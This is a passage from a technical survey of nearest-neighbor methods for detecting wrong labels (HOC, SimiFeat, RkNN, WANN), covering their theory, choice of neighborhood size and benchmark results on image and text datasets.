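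Text and tables are harder than images. *Beyond Images* tested HOC on AG's News, a dataset of news articles in four categories, with embeddings from BERT, an older language model from Google. Its error measure is half the one used above, which would make the CIFAR-10 figure about 0.05. On the news articles, the error was 0.13 with about 18% noise and 0.07 with about 54%. *Beyond Images* suggests that noisier labels gave a better estimate because the original labels of some datasets already contained mistakes, which matter less once there are many others. Neighbors from different classes would produce the same pattern, as in the table of biases above.

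At worst, an estimate can be useless. On Splice, one of the tabular datasets in *Beyond Images*, with two classes and 240 features per row, HOC's error was 0.17 at 40% noise in both classes. Setting all four entries of T to 0.5, as if every label were a coin flip, would have given an error of only 0.10.

*Beyond Images* attributes such failures to similarity measures that weight every entry of an embedding equally. In BERT embeddings, for instance, some entries may reflect common words such as "the" and "is", which are of little use for identifying an article's category. The paper's method transforms the embedding into uncorrelated components, weights each component by how much information it carries about the label, and then runs HOC with the new similarities. The weights have to come from the noisy labels, but by one measure of information, the noise does not change the ranking of the components,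 at least for two classes whose errors do not depend on the individual example. In that case, it shrinks every component's value by the same factor.

With these weights, the error on the news articles fell from 0.13 to 0.08 at the lowest noise level. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, it fell from 0.08 to 0.03. On Splice, weighting the features brought the error below 0.06, with or without the step that removes correlations. Better weights help only if some part of the embedding reflects the concept.

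### One noise rate or many

A single transition matrix hides differences between regions of the embedding space. Zhu and colleagues therefore also ran HOC on small neighborhoods, treating the noise as constant within each. For CIFAR-10 they used 300 neighborhoods of 250 images. On the crowd labels, these local matrices had an average error of 0.110, slightly higher than the single matrix's 0.097.

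Image classifiers were trained with the estimated matrices used to correct for label errors. The noise was artificial and depended on the image, and 60% of the labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 77.4% with local matrices and 70.7% with a single matrix. On CIFAR-100, it was 49.8% with local matrices and 53.0% with a single matrix. Each local matrix for CIFAR-100 has about 10,000 unknowns and was estimated from a neighborhood of 10,000 images. Smaller neighborhoods better capture how a labeler's errors vary between images but leave less data for each estimate, and the right size depends on the number of classes.

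### Ranking labels and choosing a cutoff

HOC estimates how many labels are wrong but does not identify them. SimiFeat-R, the ranking version of SimiFeat, combines the estimate with a score for each label. The score is the cosine similarity between an example's k-NN soft label and a vector that has a 1 for the example's own label and 0 everywhere else. This simplifies to

score = (share of votes for the example's label) / (length of the soft label)

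The length of the vote vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is 1 when all neighbors have the same label and smaller when the votes are spread over several classes. Dividing a label's score by this length raises the score when the label has few votes only because the votes are scattered.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this in the SimiFeat paper with three examples whose true class is 1:

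| Example | Soft label | Given label | Vote share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.60, 0.40, 0.00) | 1 (right) | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| B | (0.60, 0.40, 0.00) | 2 (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| C | (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 1 (right) | 0.34 | 0.59 |

C has the lowest vote share, so a detector that used vote share to flag one label would flag C, even though C's label is right and narrowly won its vote. The cosine score is lowest for B. Zhu and colleagues also tried treating the soft label as a model's prediction and scoring it with cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, but the results were not always satisfactory. For a given label, cross-entropy depends only on the vote share, so it has the same weakness.

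The cosine score makes such mistakes less likely but does not rule them out. A label that loses its vote by 49% to 51% scores 0.69, higher than C's 0.59. The choice of score makes no difference when there are only two classes, such as "harmful" and "safe". A larger share for one label then means a smaller share for the other, so the cosine score and the vote share always rank labels in the same order.

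SimiFeat-R ranks the examples separately for each given label. This matters because classes differ in how compact they are. If fish photographs form a tight cluster and cat photographs lie among the dogs, many correctly labeled cats will have lower scores than mislabeled fish, and a single ranking for all classes would flag too many cats.

The number of flags in each ranking comes from Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a label given the true class into the probability of the true class given the label:

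P(true class j | label j) = T_jj · p_j / P(label j)

HOC estimates T_jj and p_j, and P(label j) is the share of examples with that label. For labeler B from the earlier table, a "safe" label is right with probability 0.90 × 0.36 / 0.50, or about 0.65, and a "harmful" label with probability 0.725 × 0.64 / 0.50, or about 0.93. Among 1,000 replies, 500 have each label, so SimiFeat-R would flag the 176 lowest-scoring "safe" labels and the 36 lowest-scoring "harmful" ones. For labeler A, it would flag 100 in each group. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) applies the same equations and cutoff to quality ratings from language models, and *LM-mixup* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the estimated matrix in a training reward.

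Even with the correct cutoff, the detector can flag labels that are right. If it flags as many labels as are wrong, it misses one wrong label for every right label it flags, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. For example, if 140 of the 176 flagged "safe" labels were wrong, all three would be 0.80. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound on F1 that rises as the average scores of right and wrong labels move further apart and as individual scores vary less around those averages. The proof assumes the true probabilities in Bayes' rule are known, so the bound does not cover errors in HOC's estimate.

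Those errors can matter a great deal when most labels are right. If 1,000 labels in two classes were all correct and d were 0.1, a cutoff based on the pair estimate would wrongly flag about 53 of them, because the method flags a fixed number of labels however high their scores are. SimiFeat-V's neighbor vote would flag almost none if the neighbors from the other class were scattered at random, since six or more of an example's ten neighbors would very rarely come from that class.

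## When the majority of neighbors recovers the true label

SimiFeat-V compares each label with the majority of its neighbors' labels, so its flags are only as reliable as that majority. Statisticians have studied when such a majority converges to the right class as a dataset grows and when it stays wrong. Their results mostly concern two classes, so the examples below use replies that are either harmful or safe.

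### What label noise does to the vote

Let η(x) be the probability that a reply with embedding x is truly harmful. (This η is unrelated to the noise rate and the WANN reliability score, which used the same letter earlier.) The best guess from the embedding alone is "harmful" where η(x) is at least 1/2 and "safe" elsewhere. This rule is called the Bayes classifier, and its error rate is the Bayes error, R*. Where η(x) = 0.9, the rule is wrong for one reply in ten, and no rule that uses only the embedding can do better.

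Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*, describe a labeler by two error rates. In the running example, τ₊ is the probability that a harmful reply gets the label "safe", and τ₋ is the probability that a safe reply gets the label "harmful". A "harmful" label therefore arises in two ways, from a harmful reply that the labeler gets right or a safe reply that the labeler gets wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives the noisy version of η(x):

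η̂(x) = (1 − τ₊)η(x) + τ₋(1 − η(x)) = (1 − τ₊ − τ₋)η(x) + τ₋

If η barely changes within a neighborhood, η̂(x) is the share of "harmful" votes that a large neighborhood of x approaches. The outcome of the vote then depends on whether η̂(x) is above 1/2, whereas the right answer depends on whether η(x) is. Rearranging the formula shows how the two can come apart:

η̂(x) − 1/2 = (1 − τ₊ − τ₋)(η(x) − 1/2) + (τ₋ − τ₊)/2

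The first term is the true margin, shrunk by the noise. Gao and colleagues assume that τ₊ + τ₋ < 1, so the shrinking never reverses the margin's sign. The second term shifts every vote toward the class that the labeler overuses, and is zero only when the two error rates are equal.

### Symmetric noise with one neighbor and with many

Suppose the labeler flips 30% of labels in both classes, and the embedding determines the true class, so η(x) is always 0 or 1. A single neighbor then has the right label 70% of the time. A majority of 11 labels is right if at least six are, which happens about 92% of the time when the flips are independent. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of votes.

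| Votes | Majority right at 30% noise | Majority right at 40% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% |
| 5 | 84% | 68% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% |
| 21 | 97% | 83% |
| 51 | 99.9% | 93% |

More data does not remove the effect of label noise on a method that looks at only one neighbor. The nearest neighbor gets closer as the dataset grows, but if 30% of labels are flipped, its label is still wrong 30% of the time. Gao and colleagues prove that, with a flip rate of τ in both classes, the error of the one-neighbor rule ends up between R* + (1 − 2R*)τ and 2R* + (1 − 4R*)τ, where R* is the Bayes error. If R* = 0, both bounds equal τ. If R* = 0.1 and τ = 0.3, the error settles between 34% and 38%.

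Gao and colleagues show that, under symmetric noise, the error of the majority vote still approaches the Bayes error R* as long as k grows without bound while k/n shrinks to zero, where n is the number of examples. A growing k lets the flips average out, and a shrinking k/n keeps the neighbors close. Setting k to the square root of n satisfies both conditions, giving 100 neighbors among 10,000 examples and 1,000 among a million. A method whose error approaches the Bayes error as n grows is called consistent.

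Noise still has a price for a finite dataset. Gao and colleagues' upper bound on the error contains the term

2τ / ((1 − 2τ)√k)

This term is 0.25/√k at 10% noise, 1.5/√k at 30% and 4/√k at 40%. Keeping it the same size therefore takes 256 times as many neighbors at 40% noise as at 10%, and those neighbors must still be close to the example being judged.

Even a consistent vote can flag correct labels as wrong. Suppose that η(x) = 0.3 for a group of ambiguous replies and that every label is correct. The majority label is "safe", which is the best guess for each reply, but 30% of the replies are harmful. A detector that relies on the majority would flag the correct labels on all of those harmful replies. The theorems guarantee an error of R*, which is zero only if the embedding determines the label.

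With more than two classes, the vote can recover the true label under much more symmetric noise. If there are ten classes and 60% of labels are wrong, but the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, the right label still gets 40% of the votes and each wrong one gets about 6.7%. With two classes, the same noise rate would give the wrong label the majority.

### Examples that asymmetric noise misleads

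Now suppose that a nervous rater labels 40% of safe replies "harmful" but never misses a harmful one, so τ₋ = 0.4 and τ₊ = 0. Take a group of similar replies with η(x) = 0.3. The noisy value is

η̂(x) = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.58

Most of these replies are safe, but 58% of their labels are "harmful", so adding more votes makes the wrong answer more likely. A majority of 11 labels is "harmful" 71% of the time, and a majority of 101 labels about 95% of the time.

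Gao and colleagues call an example x "totally misled" when η(x) and η̂(x) lie on opposite sides of 1/2, and they call the set of these examples A₀. The table shows which examples are in A₀ for four labelers. The first two are labelers A and B from the section on noise rates.

| Labeler | τ₊ | τ₋ | Vote misled where η(x) lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | (nowhere) |
| B | 0.275 | 0.10 | 0.50 and 0.64 |
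| Nervous rater | 0 | 0.40 | 0.17 and 0.50 |
| Lax model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 and 1 |

For the first three labelers, the vote can be wrong only on ambiguous examples. When η(x) is 0 or 1, the majority is right in the limit as long as each class has an error rate below one half. The lax model breaks that condition because it labels 60% of harmful replies "safe", so even a reply that is certainly harmful has mostly "safe" labels around it. Its two error rates still add up to less than 1, which is all that Gao and colleagues assume.

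For asymmetric noise, Gao and colleagues prove that the error in the limit is at most R* plus the share of examples in the misled set. The actual error can be much lower than this bound. Reeve and Kabán (2019), in *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise*, construct an example with label error rates of 10% and 30%. On one third of the data, η(x) is constant at about 0.583, and the noise lowers it to 0.45. The vote picks the wrong class on that whole third, so the bound allows an extra error of 33 percentage points. But on that third, picking the wrong class gives an error rate of 58.3%, compared with 41.7% for the right class, so the actual extra error is about 5.6 points over the whole dataset.

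A better learner does not remove the problem. Reeve and Kabán prove that any method that is consistent on ordinary data becomes inconsistent under asymmetric noise if the misled set makes up a positive share of the data. This happens because a consistent method learns to predict the most likely observed label, which is the wrong one in the misled set. They note that earlier claims about the robustness of k-NN and other flexible models had assumed, explicitly or implicitly, either symmetric noise or an η(x) that stays away from 1/2.

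### Moving the threshold

Since asymmetric noise shifts η̂(x) by a known formula, the obvious remedy is to shift the threshold as well. An example with η(x) = 1/2 has a noisy value of

t = (1 + τ₋ − τ₊) / 2

so the vote should compare the share of "harmful" labels with t and not with 1/2. For the nervous rater, t = 0.7. The replies with 58% "harmful" labels fall below it, and the corrected vote is "safe". For the lax model, t = 0.25. A large neighborhood of certainly harmful replies has 40% "harmful" labels, which is now enough.

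Robust k-Nearest Neighbor (RkNN), from Gao and colleagues, uses this idea in what they describe as a one-sided correction to the ordinary vote. If τ₋ is larger than τ₊, RkNN changes a "harmful" result to "safe" only when the share of "harmful" labels is between 1/2 and t. If τ₊ is larger, it changes a "safe" result to "harmful" only when that share is between t and 1/2. If the error rates are equal, RkNN is the ordinary vote. Gao and colleagues use it to classify new examples, but a detector could compare its output with a recorded label, as SimiFeat-V does.

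Their proof that RkNN is consistent assumes that the user knows τ₊ and τ₋. The threshold t depends only on the difference between them, but the estimate of that difference has to be fairly accurate. If someone using the nervous rater's labels estimated the difference at 0.1 when it was really 0.4, t would be 0.55 and the replies in the example would stay misclassified.

In practice RkNN has to estimate the two rates from the same noisy labels. The lowest possible value of η̂(x) is τ₋, which it takes where η(x) = 0, and the highest is 1 − τ₊, where η(x) = 1. The method therefore computes the share of "harmful" labels around every example in the dataset and uses the smallest and largest shares. (The formula in Gao and colleagues' paper appears to swap the two estimates, which would move the threshold in the wrong direction. Reeve and Kabán's version has them the right way around.) With these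 estimates, the threshold simplifies to

t = (smallest share + largest share) / 2

This works only if some examples in the dataset are certainly safe and others certainly harmful, which Reeve and Kabán call the range assumption. RkNN cannot distinguish labeling errors from poor class separation in the embedding. Suppose every label is correct, but the embedding separates the classes so poorly that the share of harmful replies ranges from 0.1 in the safest neighborhoods to 0.8 in the most harmful ones. RkNN would estimate that the labeler is wrong on 10% of safe replies and 20% of harmful ones, and would lower the threshold to 0.45.

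The neighborhoods also need to be large, because extremes are sensitive to chance. Take 25,000 safe replies labeled by the nervous rater, with ten neighbors each. About 0.6% of these neighborhoods, or roughly 150, will have ten "safe" labels purely by luck. The smallest share is then 0 instead of 0.4, the threshold stays at 1/2, and nothing gets corrected. Reeve and Kabán's bound on the error of such an estimate includes a term for chance,

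√(log(6n/δ) / 2k)

where δ is the probability that the bound fails (unrelated to δ_k). For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the term is about 0.28 with 100 neighbors and 0.09 with 1,000.

Gao and colleagues tested RkNN on twenty datasets with 270 to 78,823 examples and 2 to 300 features. They flipped labels artificially and chose the neighborhood sizes by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out data. When 30% of labels in one class and 10% in the other were wrong, RkNN reached 77% accuracy on Splice, compared with 65% for ordinary k-NN, and 87% compared with 80% on Heart (270 examples). When 40% were wrong in both classes, there was no difference in error rates to correct for. RkNN then sometimes did slightly worse than k-NN, for instance 67% compared with 69% on German (1,000 examples), as one would expect because it estimates that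 zero difference imperfectly.

### Unknown noise rates and noise that varies

Gao and colleagues left open whether RkNN keeps its guarantee when it has to estimate the noise rates. Reeve and Kabán show that it does. Under their assumptions, its error approaches R* as fast as that of the best possible method on correct labels, apart from a factor that grows logarithmically with n. Two of the assumptions are familiar, namely that τ₊ + τ₋ < 1 and that η(x) gets arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 somewhere in the data. The other two describe the data without any noise:

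- Nearby examples have similar values of η. The difference between η(x) and η(x′) is at most ω·m^λ, where m is the share of the data that lies closer to x than x′ does, and ω and λ are constants. A larger λ means a smoother η.
- Few examples are nearly ambiguous. The share of examples whose η(x) is within ξ of 1/2 (but not exactly 1/2) is at most a constant times ξ^α. A larger α means fewer borderline cases, and α = 0 allows any number of them.

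The extra error then shrinks roughly as n^(−λ(α+1)/(2λ+1)). With λ = 1, halving it takes eight times as much data if α = 0 and twice as much if α = 2. Noise does not change the exponent, but the bound includes a factor of (8/(1 − τ₊ − τ₋))^(α+1), which grows with noise. At α = 0, this factor is 8 without noise and 40 when 40% of the labels in each class are wrong.

Reeve and Kabán note that, under more general conditions, unknown asymmetric noise can make learning strictly slower than it would be with correct labels. *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019) finds a threshold effect, in which the best possible rate of learning changes with how quickly η(x) approaches its extremes in the sparse tails of the data. The noise rates are hard to estimate when the only certain cases are rare and unusual.

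These results assume that the error rates are the same for every example in a class, but a weak model's error rates vary within a class. If the rates depend on x, the formula for η̂(x) still holds at each point, with τ₊(x) and τ₋(x) in place of the constants. Suppose a model misses 40% of harmful replies in some area and makes no mistakes on safe ones there. Where η(x) = 0.95, the noisy value is 0.57 and the vote is right, but where η(x) = 0.6, the noisy value is 0.36 and the vote is wrong.

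For this harder case, Reeve and Kabán cite *Classification with Imperfect Training Labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018), which gives convergence rates for ordinary k-NN when the noise varies with the example, provided the noise becomes symmetric as η(x) approaches 1/2. The rearranged formula shows why such a condition is needed. Near η(x) = 1/2 the true margin is almost zero, so even a small difference between the two error rates decides the vote. Further away, it takes a larger difference to change the outcome.

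Many raters probably fail this condition, because their habits affect their labels most in doubtful cases. A model that calls a reply "safe" whenever it is unsure has its most unequal error rates where the theory needs them to be equal. Where the true class is certain, the majority label depends on the local error rate, so a labeler that makes few errors overall can still mislabel most neighbors of one kind of reply.

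### How many neighbors to use

The theorems let k grow with the dataset, but a user has one dataset and must pick a number. In the SimiFeat paper, Zhu and colleagues analyze this choice for two classes, with an error rate that may vary between examples but never exceeds e. Their Proposition 4.1 gives a lower bound on the probability that the vote finds the true class:

P(vote is correct) ≥ (1 − δ_k) · V_k

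The first factor is the probability that the example and all k neighbors share a true class, and it falls as k grows. The second, V_k, is the probability that fewer than half of k + 1 independent labels are wrong when each is wrong with probability e:

V_k = Σ_l C(k+1, l) · e^l · (1 − e)^(k+1−l), for l from 0 to ⌈(k+1)/2⌉ − 1

Here C(k+1, l) counts the ways to choose which l of the k+1 labels are wrong. V_k generally rises with k if e is below 1/2 and falls if e is above 1/2, because a larger vote makes the more common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right.

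Zhu and colleagues compare k = 5 with k = 20 at e = 0.4. V_k is 0.544 for k = 5 and 0.826 for k = 20, which is 1.52 times as large. If δ₅ = 0.2, the bound for k = 5 is 0.8 × 0.544, or about 0.44. The bound for k = 20 is (1 − δ₂₀) × 0.826, which is higher only if δ₂₀ is below about 0.47.

| k | Votes, including the example's own | V_k at e = 0.4 | Bound beats k = 5 (with δ₅ = 0.2) if δ_k is below |
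|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.683 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.544 | – |
| 10 | 11 | 0.753 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 21 | 0.826 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 51 | 0.927 | 0.53 |

The value for k = 5 is low because six votes can split three to three, and the bound counts every tie as a failure. This makes four neighbors look better than five. SimiFeat breaks ties at random, and if half of them are broken correctly, the value for k = 5 rises to 0.683, the same as for k = 4. In that case, k = 20 is better than k = 5 only if δ₂₀ is below about 0.34. An even k avoids ties between two classes.

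To choose k, Zhu and colleagues measured δ_k on CIFAR-10 with several embedding models and calculated the bound for each k. For most models, the bound rose and then fell as k increased. The exception was the network that had memorized the correct CIFAR-10 labels. Its δ_k stayed close to zero because each class has 5,000 images, far more than any k they tried. They used k = 10 in all their CIFAR experiments because the bound was relatively high there for every model.

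The bound is a rough guide because it counts the vote as wrong if even one neighbor comes from another class. On CIFAR-10 with CLIP embeddings, an image and its ten neighbors share a class 64% of the time. At e = 0.4, the bound is 0.64 × 0.753, or 0.48, which is worse than a coin flip between two classes. The vote is right much more often than the bound suggests. In the earlier example, where δ₁₀ was 0.40 because 5% of neighbors came from another class, the bound is 0.45, but the vote is right about 73% of the time.

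This affects the choice of k. Let d be the chance that a neighbor belongs to the other class. Its label then matches the example's true class with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2d)(1 − 2e)/2

so a larger vote helps as long as d does not rise too quickly. Suppose that doubling k from 10 to 20 also doubles d, from 5% to 10%. The bound falls from 0.45 to 0.10, which suggests that k = 20 is a terrible choice. But the actual chance of a correct vote rises from about 73% to about 77%. The bound is therefore likely to favor neighborhoods that are too small when the labels are very noisy.

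Reeve and Kabán's analysis describes the same tradeoff without requiring pure neighborhoods, and its best k grows like n^(2λ/(2λ+1)). For 50,000 examples, ignoring constants, that is about 1,400 neighbors if λ = 1 and about 6 if λ = 0.1. This may help explain how Bahri and colleagues could use k = 500 on most datasets while SimiFeat uses 10. Bahri and colleagues use logits from a network trained on the task, which should separate the classes more cleanly than a general-purpose embedding does. In practice λ is unknown. Cross-validation can choose k without it, but if the held-out labels are also weak, it selects a k that predicts those labels well, including their mistakes.

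### Letting the number of neighbors vary

Using a single k for both crowded and sparse parts of the data can make the vote less accurate, as Di Salvo and colleagues show on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In their version of CIFAR-10, the largest class had 5,000 images and the smallest had 50. For any image in the smallest class, at least two of its 51 nearest neighbors must therefore come from other classes, however good the embedding is. They added up to 60% wrong labels and compared votes of 11 and 51 neighbors with WANN, which picks a k between 11 and 51 for each new example. The vote of 11 was generally more accurate when there was little noise, and the vote of 51 was more accurate when there was a lot. WANN stayed close to the better of the two at every noise level, and over all the runs it was significantly more accurate than the other methods they compared.

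WANN gives a new example the neighborhood size of its nearest training example, a rule that follows from the same tradeoff. It uses larger neighborhoods near doubtful labels to reduce the influence of chance, and smaller ones near reliable labels to keep the neighborhood specific. Di Salvo and colleagues based the lower limit of 11 neighbors on Zhu and colleagues' finding that ten work well.

The rule, however, depends heavily on the nearest neighbor's label. If 30% of labels are wrong at random in an otherwise clean cluster, about 30% of new examples will have a mislabeled nearest neighbor. Those examples get k = 51 and the rest get about 11, although both groups lie in the same place and face the same noise. This does little harm in a large cluster, where 51 neighbors are as pure as 11, but in a class with 50 examples it can add dozens of votes from other classes. Averaging the preferred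 k over several neighbors would make the choice steadier. The evidence for WANN's rule is experimental, and the consistency theorems above do not cover it because they assume the same k for every example.

### Where real embeddings and weak models strain the theorems

Gao and colleagues assume that η is Lipschitz, which means that there is a constant L for which

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

In words, η cannot change faster than a fixed rate as one moves through the embedding space. Every function on a finite dataset satisfies this for some L, but L may be so large that the guarantee is empty. Take the two algebra solutions that differ by a minus sign. If their embeddings are 0.01 apart and one solution is certainly right and the other certainly wrong, L is at least 100. The bound for symmetric noise contains the term

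5 · max(L, √L) · √d · (k/n)^(1/(1+d))

where d now stands for the number of dimensions. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so with L = 100 the bound is useless unless k/n is extremely small. For the topic of the solutions, the same embedding could have a small L.

The same term shrinks more slowly with added data in higher dimensions. In two dimensions, halving it takes eight times as much data. In the 1,024 dimensions of the embeddings that Di Salvo and colleagues use, it would take 2^1025 times as much, a number with 309 digits. Read literally, the bound is no help for any modern embedding.

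Neighbor votes work because real embeddings do not fill their space evenly. Reeve and Kabán's smoothness condition suits such data better, because it measures how close two points are by the share of the data that lies between them, without using the number of dimensions. For a Lipschitz η and data spread throughout a d-dimensional cube, λ is 1/d, and the problem with high dimensions returns. If the data form a few tight groups with one class each, λ may be much larger.

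Di Salvo and colleagues also warn that distances distinguish examples less well in high dimensions, and they test linear discriminant analysis (LDA) as a remedy. LDA uses the labels to find the directions that best separate the classes. It produces one fewer direction than there are classes, so it reduces CIFAR-10 embeddings from 1,024 numbers to nine. The compressed embeddings gave some of the largest gains in accuracy when the labels were correct, but the gains vanished with noisy labels unless the researchers first used WANN's reliability score to remove the most doubtful ones. Reducing the dimension can help, but choosing the directions from weak labels lets errors in those labels affect the distances.

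Those errors matter to the theorems because the proofs treat the positions of the examples as fixed and the label errors as random. Embeddings from a frozen pretrained model satisfy this assumption, but logits from a network trained on the doubtful labels do not.

Independence is the assumption that a weak model strains most. If any two neighbors' errors have correlation ρ, the share of wrong labels among k neighbors varies as much as it would among only

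k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent labels. With ρ = 0.1, 11 neighbors are worth 5.5 independent votes, 51 are worth 8.5 and 500 are worth 9.8. The number never exceeds 1/ρ. For the weak model in the section on noise rates, which was wrong on 20% of replies and gave different labels to 16% of neighbor pairs, the correlation is 0.5, so a neighborhood of any size is worth at most two independent votes. Larger neighborhoods help only if they reach beyond the replies on which the model makes the same mistake, and those more distant replies are less likely to share the example's true class.

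## How accurately neighbor-based detectors find wrong labels

Zhu and colleagues tested SimiFeat on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with four kinds of wrong labels. One came from crowd workers. The other three were artificial: 60% symmetric noise, 30% asymmetric noise in which every mislabeled image of a class got the same wrong label, and 40% instance-dependent noise.

### SimiFeat against detectors that train on the noisy labels

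The 2022 tests compared SimiFeat with four detectors, all of which train a network on the noisy labels:

- Confident learning uses the network's predicted probabilities to set cutoffs, and flags labels with too little probability.
- CORES adds a penalty during training that is meant to prevent memorization, and sieves out suspect examples.
- TracIn measures how strongly each example influences the network's own prediction on it, because wrong labels tend to have a large influence. It only ranks examples, so Zhu and colleagues gave it the cutoffs from confident learning.
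- Deep k-NN is the vote among logits from Bahri and colleagues. Their code was not public, so Zhu and colleagues rebuilt it by running SimiFeat's vote on logits.

All the methods used a ResNet34, a mid-sized image network. SimiFeat used one pretrained on the CIFAR images without labels. The table gives each method's F1 for finding wrong labels, next to the F1 from flagging every label.

| Dataset and noise | Flag everything | Confident learning | TracIn | CORES | Deep k-NN | SimiFeat-V | SimiFeat-R |
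|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, crowd (16%) | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric (60%) | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric (30%) | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent (40%) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100, crowd (40%) | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
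| CIFAR-100, symmetric (60%) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric (30%) | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent (40%) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

SimiFeat had the highest score in six of the eight rows, and its lead was largest on the crowd labels for CIFAR-10. Several competitors did no better than a detector that flags the whole dataset. On CIFAR-100, these were deep k-NN with crowd labels, and confident learning and TracIn with instance-dependent noise. CORES had the highest score in the other two rows but found almost no wrong labels in four of the rest. Someone without true labels could not tell whether a detector was working well or failing in these ways.

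The ranking version beat the vote in every CIFAR-10 test. On CIFAR-100, the vote did slightly better for asymmetric and instance-dependent noise, probably because HOC, which sets the ranking's cutoffs, is less reliable with a hundred classes.

The deep k-NN column only roughly indicates how well the original method performs. The rebuilt version apparently used 10 neighbors, as SimiFeat does, while Bahri and colleagues used 500. On the other hand, Zhu and colleagues reported results from its best training epoch, which nobody could identify without the true labels.

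### When every method gets the same embeddings

SimiFeat and its competitors used different detection rules and different embeddings in that comparison. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which every method started from the same frozen CLIP model. The competitors could train only one linear layer on top of it with the noisy labels.

| Dataset and noise | Best competitor | SimiFeat-V | SimiFeat-R |
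|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, crowd | 0.832 (CORES) | 0.874 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 0.969 (CORES) | 0.964 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 0.808 (TracIn) | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent | 0.889 (CORES) | 0.871 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100, crowd | 0.793 (TracIn) | 0.763 | 0.792 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 0.923 (CORES) | 0.869 | 0.905 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 0.650 (deep k-NN) | 0.735 | 0.681 |
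| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent | 0.855 (CORES) | 0.800 | 0.774 |

SimiFeat now leads in four of the eight rows, and two of its four losses are by 0.002 or less. On the CIFAR-10 crowd labels, TracIn rose from 0.55 to 0.82 and deep k-NN from 0.56 to 0.83, while SimiFeat-R rose only from 0.83 to 0.87. Most of the original gap therefore came from what the competitors were training rather than from the neighbor vote. CLIP's embeddings are better than what a ResNet34 learns from noisy labels, and a single linear layer has less capacity to memorize mistakes. The test changed both at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

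Comparing Deep k-NN with SimiFeat-V isolates the choice between embeddings and logits, because both used the same model and the same vote and differed only in whether they measured distance before or after the linear layer. The vote on CLIP's embeddings scored higher in all eight rows, by 0.04 to 0.12.

SimiFeat also has the advantage of consistency, which the column of best competitors doesn't show because the best competitor changes from row to row. CORES is in that column five times, but it scored 0.12 and 0.07 on asymmetric noise and 0.39 on the CIFAR-100 crowd labels. SimiFeat-V never scored below 0.73.

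### Retraining on the labels that survive

Bahri and colleagues retrained on the filtered labels at eleven noise rates from 0 to 100% and reported the area under the test-error curve, where lower is better. In one set of tests, 5% of the labels were trusted and the noise replaced other labels with random ones. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, filtering cut the area from 4.95 to 1.62. On CIFAR-10, the area fell from 6.74 to 5.03, compared with 5.43 for the best method that corrects for noise without removing examples.

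On CIFAR-100, filtering made the result slightly worse, with an area of 9.57 compared with 9.29 for training on all the data. Bahri and colleagues suspect that the logits' 100 dimensions make the neighbor search less reliable. Their filter was also weaker on CIFAR-10 and SVHN when half of the corrupted labels were changed to one fixed wrong class. They explain that structured errors like these are harder for a majority of neighbors to outvote than random ones.

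On Clothing1M, Zhu and colleagues reached a best test accuracy of 70.32% when they trained on all one million images. They reached 72.37% and 73.64% after SimiFeat removed about 23% of the images, and 72.54% when it used CLIP embeddings and removed 30%. These figures come from the best epoch, which a user again could not identify, but the gains at the last epoch were at least as large. Methods that handle the noise during training did about as well, with 73.24% for CORES and 73.39% for a correction based on HOC's matrix.

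*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counted the wrong labels that remained after relabeling, which a gain in accuracy does not show. It used about 32,000 Clothing1M images whose labels people had checked by hand. Docta, a tool that relabels images by a neighbor vote or ranking like SimiFeat's, used CLIP embeddings and lowered the share of wrong labels from 38.3% to 35.5%. Relabeling is a harder test than flagging, because it can replace a wrong label with another wrong one, but this reduction is still small.

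### Newer detectors on images

Nguyen and colleagues propose CANOLA, which goes back to training on the noisy labels. It first trains two networks on all the data, then continues training one on everything and the other only on examples whose labels match the networks' predictions. It uses the second network to estimate a transition matrix, then trains that network further on the whole dataset, using the matrix to account for the labeler's errors. Once training has settled, CANOLA blends the network's predictions into the labels and starts again.

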